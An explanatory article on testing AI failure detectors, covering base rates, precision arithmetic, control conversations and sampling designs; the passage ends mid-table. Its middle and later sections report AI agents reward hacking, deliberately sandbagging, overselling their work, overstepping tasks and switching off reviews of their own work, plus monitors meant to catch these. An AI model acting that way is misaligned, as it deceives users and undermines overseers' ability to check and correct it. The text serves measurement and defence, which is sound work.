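# Testing failure detectors for conversational AI: control conversations, base rates and false-positive estimates

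## What a failure detector is tested on, and what the test measures

A failure detector is a program that reads conversations with an AI system and flags those in which the system failed in some defined way. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled conversations. Some are probes, small classifiers that read the AI model's internal activations instead of its words. Others are judges, which are separate language models given the conversation and written instructions on what to look for. Companies and researchers build detectors because nobody can read all the conversations. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites a count of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025.

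A failure detector needs testing before anyone relies on its flags. The test needs both positive cases, which contain the failure, and control conversations (controls), which should not. A flag on a control counts as a false positive. Only the controls provide evidence about false positives, so poorly chosen controls give a poor estimate of the false-positive rate, even if the positive cases are good.

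The failures vary a great deal. In what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the assistant gives wrong information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. *TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue that moves from booking a hotel to finding an attraction to planning a taxi, in which each reply looks reasonable but the user's task still fails. An assistant can also miss a suicide risk when the signals, as OpenAI describes them, are scattered over many messages and become clear only with time. In cases like these the user may never complain, so a search for angry users would not find them.

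### How often failures happen

The base rate of a failure is the share of real conversations that contain it. Some failures have a high base rate. Potts and Sudhof used language models to annotate 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for the release of their chats without their names. The models tagged 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations as failures of some kind. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong.

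That figure depends heavily on what counts as a failure. An earlier version of the same study counted only conversations tagged "goal failure", left out those that ended in an immediate refusal, and used a different annotating model. It found failures in 29,640 of 168,563 conversations, or 18%. Two reasonable protocols applied to the same collection therefore gave base rates that differ by a factor of more than three.

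The failure rate also depends on the AI system. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-turn prompts from WildChat and had four newer models answer them. The rate was 41.7% for the original replies and under 10% for the newer models' replies. The annotator, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the four newer models, so the exact size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, though its direction is hard to doubt.

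Failures in mental-health emergencies, by contrast, are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that involve psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show indicators of suicide or self-harm. These are rates of risky situations, and the assistant may respond well in most of them. The base rate of missed suicide risk must therefore be lower, but these estimates don't show by how much.

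### Four outcomes and three rates

Take an illustrative detector for a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations. It flags 80% of the failures and 1% of the conversations without a failure. Over 100,000 real conversations, it produces these results:

| | Failure present | Failure absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 999 false positives | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 98,901 true negatives | 98,921 |
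| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of failures that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100. Medical writers call it sensitivity and computer scientists call it recall. The false-positive rate is the share of failure-free conversations that the detector flags, here 999 out of 99,900. Specificity is one minus this rate. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that contain the failure, here 80 out of 1,079, or 7.4%.

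The first two rates each stay within one column of the table. Precision runs across both columns, and so it depends on how large the columns are. Write b for the base rate, s for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate. A fraction b·s of all conversations are correctly flagged failures, and a fraction (1−b)·f are false alarms, which gives

precision = b·s / (b·s + (1−b)·f).

With b = 0.001, s = 0.8 and f = 0.01, this gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), the same 7.4%. A reviewer would read more than a dozen flagged conversations for every real failure.

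Now put the same detector through a balanced test with 1,000 failures and 1,000 controls. It flags 800 of the failures and 10 of the controls. Precision on the test set is 800 out of 810, or 98.8%. Nothing about the detector has changed, and nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. (Ten flagged controls are few, and another sample of 1,000 could easily contain six or fifteen; the example leaves that uncertainty aside.)

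Holding s at 80% and f at 1%, the formula gives the following for other base rates, again per 100,000 conversations:

| Base rate | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (the balanced test) | 40,000 | 500 | 98.8% |
| 18% | 14,400 | 820 | 94.6% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

A false-positive rate of 1% is a minor problem when a failure is as common as the 18% in the earlier WildChat count, but it produces about 100 false positives for every real case when the failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The number of false positives barely changes in the lower rows of the table because nearly every conversation is failure-free, and the detector flags 1% of those.

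Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not reveal the problem. The illustrative detector correctly classifies 99.0% of the 100,000 conversations, but a detector that never flags anything would correctly classify 99.9%.

### Base rate and control share

The builder of the balanced test chose a control share of 50%, meaning that half of its conversations are controls. With 9,000 controls of the same kind instead of 1,000, the detector would flag about 90 of them, and precision on the test set would fall from 98.8% to 89.9%. The true-positive and false-positive rates would not change, apart from chance variation. Precision on a test set therefore depends on the builder's choice of control share as well as on the detector, and it applies to real use only if the share of failures in the test matches the base rate there.

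Builders often have good reason to enrich a test set, which means making failures much more common in it than in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports tests of ChatGPT models on conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. These tests evaluate the assistant rather than a detector, but they are enriched in the same way. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A random sample of ordinary traffic would have contained very few such cases. Enrichment does no harm as long as nobody treats the proportion of failures in the test set as a base rate.

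*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) is an early account of the base-rate problem in automatic detectors, in this case ones that watch computer systems for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging what a positive result means without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms are genuine. If detection drops to 70%, the genuine share falls only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to around 2% even with perfect detection.

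Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. The same is true of the conversational example, where raising the true-positive rate from 80% to 100% lifts precision from 7.4% to only 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate lifts it to 13.8%. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, about a twelfth of its current level. Even that may not be enough, because Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and other plants to suggest that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He had no such experiments from computer security, and he acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption.

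Axelsson's paper also makes a point about controls that has received less notice than its formula. The largest evaluation of intrusion detectors at the time ran them on simulated network traffic with attacks inserted. The detectors' detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack, but their false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected that this was because the experimenters had varied the attacks between training and test but had kept the harmless background traffic the same. He could not check because US export restrictions kept the data from him. If he was right, the test gave little information about how often the detectors would raise false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless activity.

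Harmless background traffic serves the same purpose as control conversations in a test of a failure detector. The idea comes from laboratory experiments, where an experimenter repeats the procedure without the key ingredient or measures an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. If a result still appears, something other than the treatment produced it. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, trace how the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleagues brought this idea into studies of disease under the name "negative control". By their definition, a valid negative control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study and must be open to the same sources of bias as the thing it stands in for.

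The analogy with conversations is loose, because an epidemiologist's negative control is a variable, while a control conversation is a case in a test set. Still, both conditions have a counterpart. A control conversation must be free of the failure, which builders often assume without checking, and it should contain whatever else might trigger the detector. For a suicide-risk detector, a recipe request meets the first condition but does almost nothing to meet the second, while a student's question about suicide in *Hamlet* goes some way toward meeting both.

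### Turns and conversations

What Axelsson called the unit of analysis is how much material a detector examines before it can be said to have caught or missed something. He admitted to sidestepping the question of what the unit should be, and fixed it at ten log records. Conversations have at least three possible units: the single turn (a user's message and the reply), the whole conversation, and the user over some period. The choice changes the numbers a good deal. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07% of weekly users but about 0.01% of messages.

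False-positive rates shift in the same way. Suppose that a detector checks every turn, wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless turns, and thereby flags any conversation in which it fires at least once. A harmless conversation of 20 turns gives it 20 chances to go wrong. If the turns err independently, the chance that it gets through all of them without a false alarm is 0.995 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 90.5%. The false-positive rate per conversation is therefore

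1 − (0.995)^20 ≈ 9.5%.

Confusing the two units can cause a large error in estimated precision. At a base rate of 0.1% and a true-positive rate of 80% per conversation, precision is 13.8% if the false-positive rate is 0.5%, but 0.8% if it is 9.5%.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, and it gives a result close to the worst case. If no two false alarms fell in the same conversation, the rate per conversation would be 20 × 0.5%, or 10%. If a few conversations had a false alarm at every turn and the rest had none, it would be 0.5%. Knowing only the turn-level rate, we can't tell where in this twentyfold range a detector lies.

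Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied task-oriented dialogue, in which a user wants something concrete, such as a train ticket or a restaurant table. The dialogues come from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations between people about hotels, trains, restaurants and similar services. The detector, TRACER, reads a dialogue turn by turn. At each turn it uses the running record of what the user has asked for (area: north; food: Italian) and five measures of how that record has been changing, such as how often a value has flipped and how many contradictions have built up. From these it estimates the probability that the whole dialogue will fail, and it flags the dialogue when the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold on a separate development set to keep the false-positive rate at or below 15%.

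In the TRACER evaluation, a successful dialogue counts as a false positive if the detector fires at any turn. By this measure, TRACER had a false-positive rate of 14.1% on the test set and caught 54.0% of the failing dialogues. When the dialogue up to each turn is scored as a separate case, the same detector on the same dialogues had a true-positive rate of only 28.3%.

The development results also allow a rough estimate of the false-positive rate per partial dialogue. At the lowest threshold, where TRACER fired immediately on essentially every dialogue, its precision was 19.9%, so about a fifth of the partial dialogues must have come from failed dialogues. At the chosen threshold, its precision was 48.9% and its true-positive rate was 23.3%. Putting these into the precision formula and solving for f gives about 6%. If errors at that rate were independent, a successful dialogue of seven turns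 (an illustrative length, but probably close to typical here) would get a false alarm about 35% of the time. The actual rate per dialogue on the development set was 14.8%.

It is unsurprising that the false alarms cluster, because each partial dialogue contains the one before it, and whatever raised the score at the fourth turn is usually still in the record at the fifth. Dialogues also differ in how much confusion they contain. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that false positives often occurred in conversations that went through real confusion and then recovered. In one, the search switched from restaurants to attractions and back, and the dialogue ended in success. A conversation like that may produce several false alarms while a smooth one produces none.

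TRACER predicts failures in service dialogues, and the degree of clustering could be quite different for a judge that checks open-ended chat for missed suicide risk. A builder who wants a rate per conversation therefore has to run the detector over whole control conversations and count each one once. The length of the controls also matters, because a single-turn conversation gives a turn-by-turn detector only one chance to raise a false alarm. In the sample Potts and Sudhof drew for the earlier version of their study, 63.5% of the WildChat conversations had only one turn.

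## The case for enriched test sets with separate controls

Testing a detector requires conversations that contain the failure. Suppose a builder wants 200 examples of a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations. Labelers would have to read about 200,000 randomly drawn conversations to find that many. At an illustrative five minutes each, this would take more than 16,000 hours, nearly all of them on conversations without the failure.

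The alternative is to collect failures and controls separately. The builder gathers failures from sources such as complaints, incident reports and keyword searches, or provokes them by instructing a model to misbehave, then adds, say, 5,000 controls. The builder estimates the true-positive rate from the failures and the false-positive rate from the controls, then uses the precision formula to combine them with whatever base rate applies in real use. The test still has 200 failures, so people now label 5,200 conversations, plus any they discarded while searching for failures. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 50 of the controls, which is enough for a rough estimate of that rate.

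Medical researchers do the same with rare diseases. In a case-control or "two-gate" design, they recruit patients with a confirmed disease to estimate a test's sensitivity and, separately, people without it to estimate specificity. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in an abstract for *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe using this design to evaluate hearing screening for children starting school. They knew that methodologists discourage it for anything beyond the initial evaluation of a test because of the risk of bias, but they felt they had no choice because the condition was so rare.

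The design can work well when cases and controls come from one known population. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* reports a test of this in patients whose doctors suspected a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The researchers had results for the whole group and drew smaller case-control samples from it in 100 simulations. On average, the samples gave accuracy estimates similar to those from the whole group. In medicine, the design saves money when researchers already know who has the condition and the test is expensive, because they need to test only part of the group. The parallel with conversations is incomplete because a failure detector is usually easy to run, and the harder task is finding out which conversations failed.

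### What has to stay fixed

The argument assumes that the two rates stay the same when the mix of failures and controls changes. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, write the assumption as

p(x, y; η) = p(x | y) · P(y; η),

where x is a case (here, a conversation), y records whether it contains the failure, and η is the base rate. Only the second factor depends on η. In other words, the failures in the test set must be the same sort of conversations as the failures in real use, and the controls must be the same sort as real failure-free conversations. Only the proportions may differ. If that holds, the detector flags the same share of each group however large the groups are, and precision at any base rate follows by arithmetic.

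This is a strong assumption. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that separately recruited patients and healthy controls tend to make medical tests look better than they are. But reusing the precision from a test set requires more than reusing the two rates, because it depends on the same assumption and also requires the test set's mix of failures and controls to match real use.

Brabec and colleagues go further and argue that a builder shouldn't try to match the real mix. They took a set of photographs in which one in 1,000 showed an agama, a kind of lizard, and estimated how precise an image classifier would be if agamas made up one in 100. They did this first by keeping every photograph and applying the formula, and then by randomly deleting about nine-tenths of the photographs without agamas to reach the new ratio. When they repeated the deletion 30 times, the precision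 estimates varied considerably, even though each reduced set still held 5,000 photographs, because the deleted photographs had contained most of the evidence about false positives.

Matching the mix can be even more wasteful when failures are rare. A builder with 200 failures and 5,000 controls who wanted a test set with a base rate of 0.1% would have to discard all but five of the failures, leaving far too few to estimate a true-positive rate.

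A case from finance allows a rough check on whether the two rates carry over better than precision does. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) studied a program that scanned stock-index futures prices for jumps caused by official economic announcements, and checked its detections against the official calendar. On 200 first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a jobs report, 91% of the program's detections were real. On 1,569 business days from roughly the second and third weeks of the month, 10.5% of which had an inflation report, 18% were real.

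Carrying over the 91% would have given an estimate five times too high. The alternative is to carry over the two rates. The counts imply that on the Fridays the program flagged 111 of about 164 announcements and 11 of the other 36 dates. With those rates and a base rate of 10.5%, the formula predicts a precision of about 21%, close to the measured 18%. Some of that closeness is luck, because the false-positive rate is based on only 36 dates. Ordinary trading days probably also resemble one another more than ordinary chats do, so the result only modestly supports the assumption for conversational data.

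Huang and colleagues also ran the program on a calendar of Federal Reserve meetings. Every date had an announcement, so any detection was bound to be correct, and the program's perfect precision was no evidence about false positives.

### How METR built MALT

METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, released MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts, in October 2025. Each transcript records a model working through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. The transcripts are not chats, but the way METR built the dataset shows what an enriched test set involves in practice. METR had begun using language-model judges, which it calls monitors, to look for behaviour that would spoil its evaluations, but it had no labelled examples to check them on. It cared most about reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by bypassing the task's rules, and sandbagging,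 in which an agent deliberately underperforms.

The staff first searched the runs they already had for anomalous scores and words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used models to help sort the transcripts. A person then reviewed each run of reward hacking before it went into the set. The search produced 103 natural examples of reward hacking, 32 of agents giving up with plenty of resources left, 15 of agents reasoning about the task in a way that METR wanted to track, and 34 of miscellaneous behaviour, but no severe sandbagging.

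METR therefore provoked the behavior by writing prompts that told models to sabotage tasks, refuse certain kinds of work or otherwise hold back without getting caught. These prompts yielded 1,505 runs. For the sandbagging runs, METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which followed such instructions more reliably than the other models it tried.

In the prompted runs, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the user had told it to sabotage the task, so a monitor could have scored well by spotting that remark. METR had another model remove such remarks. It also put the reasoning from all the other runs through the same procedure, so that the editing itself would not distinguish the positive cases from the controls. Staff checked a hundred runs and found no incorrect edits.

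MALT has 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 tasks. Its controls include 1,014 runs that people read and confirmed were benign. Another 8,229 are unlabelled controls, which METR presumes are free of the behaviour but nobody has reviewed thoroughly. Judging from the reviewed runs, METR expects this presumption to be wrong for about 6% of them, or nearly 500 runs. Errors on that scale could roughly double an apparent false-positive rate of 5%. METR reports its monitor results only on the reviewed part of the set.

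Each monitor read a transcript in chunks and gave a score from 0 to 10. METR compared the monitors at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%, because it estimated that its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that setting, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. These figures are detection rates, whereas precision also depends on the base rate. For reward hacking, the formula would give a precision of about 66% if one run in ten contained it, and about 15% if one in 100 did. METR warns against taking the base rate from MALT, because the search method used to build it made some kinds of run much more likely to be included.

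METR also warns that many of the prompted examples are obvious, and that real sandbagging could be much subtler or leave no trace in a transcript. It concludes that strong results on MALT are neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. This warning matters more for the sandbagging figure, which is based largely on prompted runs. The 87% figure for reward hacking is based mainly on natural examples, because prompting models to reward-hack did not work well.

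The natural examples may also be too easy. Runs with an odd score or a telltale word were more likely to enter the set, and those runs may be easier for a monitor to detect. In METR's own evaluations, monitors missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that staff found by other methods.

These problems affect the true-positive rate but not the false-positive rate, which depends only on the controls and the threshold. This is an advantage of estimating the two rates separately. If monitors caught only half as much sandbagging in real use as they did on MALT, precision at a low base rate would fall by about half, and METR could correct the estimate without changing the controls.

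MALT seems harder than many comparable test sets. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined it with other public collections of reward hacking and tested six models as judges. The four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, another set of tool-use transcripts, than on the other sources. The sources differ in length, task and labelling method, among other things, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap.

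### Precision quoted from a test set

The most common mistake with an enriched test set is to treat precision on that set as a property of the detector. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) tested a detector for multi-turn attacks on AI systems using 588 attacks and 10,066 ordinary conversations. The detector looks for misuse by the user rather than failure by the assistant, but the arithmetic is the same. It caught 534 of the attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of the ordinary conversations (1.20%). Precision on the test set was therefore 81.5%, or 534 of the 655 flagged conversations. Corll cites that precision as evidence that the detector is specific enough for production use.

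But attacks made up 5.5% of the test set only because Corll put that many in. With the two measured rates held fixed, other mixes give these results:

| Share of attacks | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| 5.5% (the test set) | 81.5% | 85.9% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 43.3% | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% | 13.1% | 98.8% |

If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the detector catches about 91 attacks in every 100,000 conversations and raises about 1,200 false alarms. Whether that is good enough for production depends on what happens to a flagged conversation. A reviewer might accept that many false alarms to catch a serious threat, but a system that blocks every flagged conversation would turn away about 13 ordinary users for each attacker it stops.

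A builder who uses the formula correctly still has to choose a base rate, and that choice can decide the result. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on coding agents that overstep their assigned task. The best detector, a language-model judge, caught 95.4% of 108 such runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 108 matched clean runs. Its precision on that balanced test was about 94%, but *StepShield* rightly did not present this as the figure for real use. It put the two rates into the formula with a failure share of 8.1% and got a precision of 60%.

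The 8.1% comes from Felicia and colleagues' own larger test set, in which 639 of 7,935 runs contain a failure. They call this share realistic, and even conservative, because other benchmarks and an industry report give higher failure rates. But they also say they had to generate their runs partly because genuine incidents are too rare for statistical evaluation. If the true share is 1%, the judge's precision is about 15%. If it is 0.1%, precision falls to 1.7%, and a reviewer would have to read nearly 60 flagged runs to find one failure.

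When the base rate is uncertain, precision is too, and a single figure doesn't show this. The illustrative detector, with an 80% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate, has a precision of 3.8% at a base rate of 0.05% and 13.8% at a base rate of 0.2%. Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against the base rate on a logarithmic scale, so that readers can find the precision for their own system.

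### Accuracy, F1 and the ROC curve

The accuracy column in Corll's case rises as precision collapses. With b for the base rate, s for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate, as before,

accuracy = b·s + (1−b)·(1−f).

As failures become rarer, the first term approaches zero and accuracy approaches 1−f, which is 98.8% for this detector. Accuracy then hardly depends on whether the detector catches any failures.

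F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. Researchers often report it because it combines the two in one number. Written out,

F1 = 2·b·s / (b + b·s + (1−b)·f).

When the base rate b falls, the numerator of F1 shrinks in proportion while the false-positive term in the denominator barely changes, so F1 falls too. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) derives the same result.

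The mix can even change which detector has the better F1. A stricter detector than the illustrative one might catch 50% of failures and wrongly flag 0.1% of failure-free conversations. The illustrative detector has the higher F1 on a balanced test set (88% against 67%), but the stricter one has the higher F1 at a base rate of 0.1% (40% against 14%). Brabec and colleagues point out that a researcher could exploit this by picking a mix at which a favoured classifier scores best.

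Most detectors give each conversation a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as that threshold moves. Each rate is calculated within one group, either failures or controls, so adding more controls of the same kind doesn't shift the curve, apart from chance variation. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen control, counting ties as half. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

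A ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't show how precision falls when positive cases are rare. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example in which reducing positive cases from 50% to 5% of the test set leaves a classifier's area under the curve at 0.934 but lowers its precision from 94.4% to 47.2%. Precision can be low even when the area is larger. *Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (2018) discusses a laboratory test with an area of 0.99, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 92%. At those rates, only 1.2% of positive results would be correct for a condition that affects one person in 1,000.

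The area under the ROC curve also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. At a base rate of 0.1%, the illustrative detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08% or less for half its flags to be genuine. That range covers less than a thousandth of the width of the ROC graph. Two detectors could have identical curves everywhere else, with one catching every failure in that range and the other catching none, and their areas would differ by at most 0.0008, which would be lost to rounding in most published comparisons.

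The area under the ROC curve also doesn't determine the false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the curve unchanged but puts more harmless conversations over a fixed threshold. In the tests by Quan and colleagues, GPT-5 Nano's scores were high in this way, and at the common threshold it wrongly flagged 35.3% of the clean cases, although its area was a middling 0.817. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had almost identical areas, 0.962 and 0.960, but their false-positive rates were 3.5% and 2.2%. In 100,000 failure-free conversations, that difference would produce about 1,300 extra false alarms.

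An area computed over several sources at once can also be misleading. If the failures from one source are easy to recognise and the controls from another are obviously harmless, a detector can score well just by telling the sources apart. Quan and colleagues therefore also computed the area within each source and averaged the results. This lowered the figure for Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.962 to 0.943 and raised it for GPT-5 Nano from 0.817 to 0.857.

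## The case for sampling real conversations at their natural rate

Every calculation from an enriched test set assumes that the set's failures and controls resemble those in real use. A builder can avoid this assumption by drawing conversations at random from real use, having people label all of them, and running the detector on the same conversations. The controls are then real failure-free conversations, in the proportions in which they occur, and any failures that turn up are real too.

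The proportions matter because a false-positive rate is an average over very different kinds of conversation. Suppose that 2% of failure-free conversations are emotional but harmless, and that a suicide-risk detector wrongly flags 30% of those and 0.4% of everything else (all illustrative numbers). Its overall false-positive rate is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4% ≈ 1.0%.

A builder whose controls include no emotional conversations will measure a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If emotional conversations make up a tenth of the controls, the measured rate will be about 3.4%. The precision formula corrects for the number of controls but not for their content, so with a true-positive rate of 80% and a base rate of 0.1%, these two rates give precision estimates of 16.7% and 2.3%. The correct figure is about 7.5%.

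The builder could reweight the controls, but that requires knowing what share of real traffic is emotional and harmless, and what share is made up of each other kind of conversation that triggers the detector. A random sample of real traffic gets these weights right, apart from chance variation, without anyone listing the kinds.

It also makes the formula unnecessary, because the labelled sample gives estimates of precision and the base rate directly.

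Another problem with constructed conversations is that somebody has to imagine what users would write. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026) used a language model to play users with 30 profiles, each combining a vulnerability with an intent. Each simulated user had three conversations of at most ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. This design tests every chatbot with the same users, which real traffic never does. But the researchers chose the mix of profiles, and a model wrote the users' words, so the set can't show how often a detector would wrongly flag conversations with ordinary users.

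Real users can express risk in ways that a researcher writing test prompts would be unlikely to think of. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who expressed risk in a code of shapes and colours, which the chatbot recognised and answered with crisis resources.

### The Ash audit

The chatbot was Ash, which Slingshot AI built for mental-health support. Stamatis and colleagues published their audit of 20,000 real conversations with it in January 2026 and later revised it. Ash has two safeguards. Its conversational model should respond to signs of suicide risk or self-harm by pointing the user to a crisis line or similar help. Separately, a classifier checks the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it confirms a risk.

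The researchers drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025. They used a language-model judge, which they had calibrated against clinical psychologists' ratings, to assess each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The number of flags gave each conversation a rough score from zero to four, so the researchers could choose the minimum score for sending a conversation to a clinician.

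In the September batch, a conversation went to clinicians for review if at least one of four runs flagged it and Ash's own classifier had missed it. This produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers raised the threshold to three flags in four runs for December. Two psychologists then sorted each conversation into one of three groups: no risk content, risk content for which Ash provided crisis resources, or risk content for which it did not. A third psychologist settled disagreements.

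The clinicians found no case of suicide risk in which the user went without crisis resources. They found three conversations (0.015% of the 20,000) that mentioned self-harm and got no response from either safeguard. This is a lower bound, as the first version of the study states, because in this part of the audit clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged.

The revised version therefore also reports a review of 600 conversations drawn at random from all 20,000. The clinicians who read them did not know what the judge or the classifier had decided. Counting three or more flags in four runs as a positive verdict, the judge did as follows:

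| | Risk content | No risk content | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Judge did not flag | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

The judge flagged all six conversations with risk content, a true-positive rate of 100% (95% interval 54.1% to 100%). It passed 589 of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2% (98.1% to 99.7%). Six of its 11 flags were correct, a precision of 55%, with an exact interval of about 23% to 83%.

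That precision doesn't depend on an assumed base rate, but it applies only to conversations like these. The judge's false-positive rate of 0.8% is close to the illustrative detector's 1%. Its precision is far higher than that detector's 7.4% mainly because about 1% of the sampled conversations contained risk content. If the judge had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on a general chatbot's traffic, and 0.1% of those conversations contained risk, its precision would be about 11%. Even for Ash, the sample covers only conversations of at least three messages from users who agreed to share their data for research. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that users who opt in may differ from other users in their distress or trust.

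The six positives were also not failures by Ash. In each one, the user expressed risk and Ash gave crisis resources. The 600 conversations therefore contained no known failure by the assistant, so the review gives no estimate of how many such failures a detector would catch. By the rule of three, which gives an approximate upper bound on the rate of an event that never occurs in a sample, the failure rate could be as high as 3 in 600, or 0.5%. That would be about 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations, compared with the three that clinicians found.

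The study's comparison with published test sets has a similar problem. Ash's conversational model gave harmful answers to 0.4% of one set of suicide and self-harm prompts and answered 11.3% of another set of suicide questions directly. The first version of the study contrasts these rates with the much lower rate in real use. But all the test prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, while only about 1% of the real conversations did. Three failures among the roughly 200 conversations with risk content would be 1.5%, which is within the test sets' range. The tests also left out the classifier and its banner, and the revised version acknowledges that a direct answer isn't in itself unsafe. Users probably write differently from the people who write test prompts, but the difference in rates is weak evidence of that.

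Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. This conflict of interest is a bigger concern for the finding that Ash rarely fails than for the judge's false-positive rate, but outsiders can't easily recheck either because the transcripts are confidential.

The researchers told the judge in one part of its instructions that the conversation may or may not have triggered Ash's detection system, and in another that it had not. If they used that wording for all 20,000 conversations, the second statement was false for some of them. It might have made the judge less likely to flag conversations, or more likely to look for something the system had missed. The judge's error rates in the test on 600 conversations include any effect of this wording, so they might not hold for a different prompt.

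### The price of six positives

Only six of the 600 labeled conversations were positives, so the interval on the true-positive rate is wide. A detector that misses four cases in ten would still catch all six about 5% of the time. The other 594 conversations were controls, which narrowed the false-positive rate to between 0.3% and 1.9%. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to measure false positives, since nearly every label goes to a control, but measuring anything about rare failures this way takes a very large number of labels.

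Getting 100 positives would take about 10,000 labels at Ash's rate of 1%, and about 100,000 at a base rate of 0.1%. If the detector caught 80 of those 100 positives, the confidence interval on its true-positive rate would still run from about 71% to 87%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 600 would more likely than not contain no positives.

Actual failures by Ash could be even rarer. If the three that the clinicians found were the only ones, a reader would have to label about 6,700 random conversations, on average, to find one failure, and about 670,000 to find 100.

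The cost of labelling is a much weaker objection when failures are common. At the 18% failure rate in the earlier WildChat count, labelling 600 random conversations would yield about 108 failures and 492 controls. A builder looking for confident wrong answers might well not need an enriched set. For a rare failure such as missed suicide risk, a supporter of natural sampling has to reduce the labelling somehow, for instance by having people read all the flagged conversations but only some of the rest, as in a two-stage audit.

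### Severe misbehaviour by coding agents

Another way to economise is to let a language-model judge do nearly all the labelling. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research lab Transluce, did this with 8,600 real sessions in which an AI agent wrote or changed software. These sessions are longer and more technical than most chats, but one of the two failures studied, overselling, has an obvious counterpart in conversation. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. The other failure is monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, for example by switching off a required review.

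The idea came partly from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, in which Ryan Greenblatt describes such behaviour in his own work with coding agents. He notes that he gives agents unusually difficult tasks and lets them run unattended for long periods, which probably makes the problems more common and more visible. His experience is good evidence that the failures exist, but it can't show how often other people encounter them.

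Part of Transluce's sample came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 sessions by open-source developers, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The judge found the following:

| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
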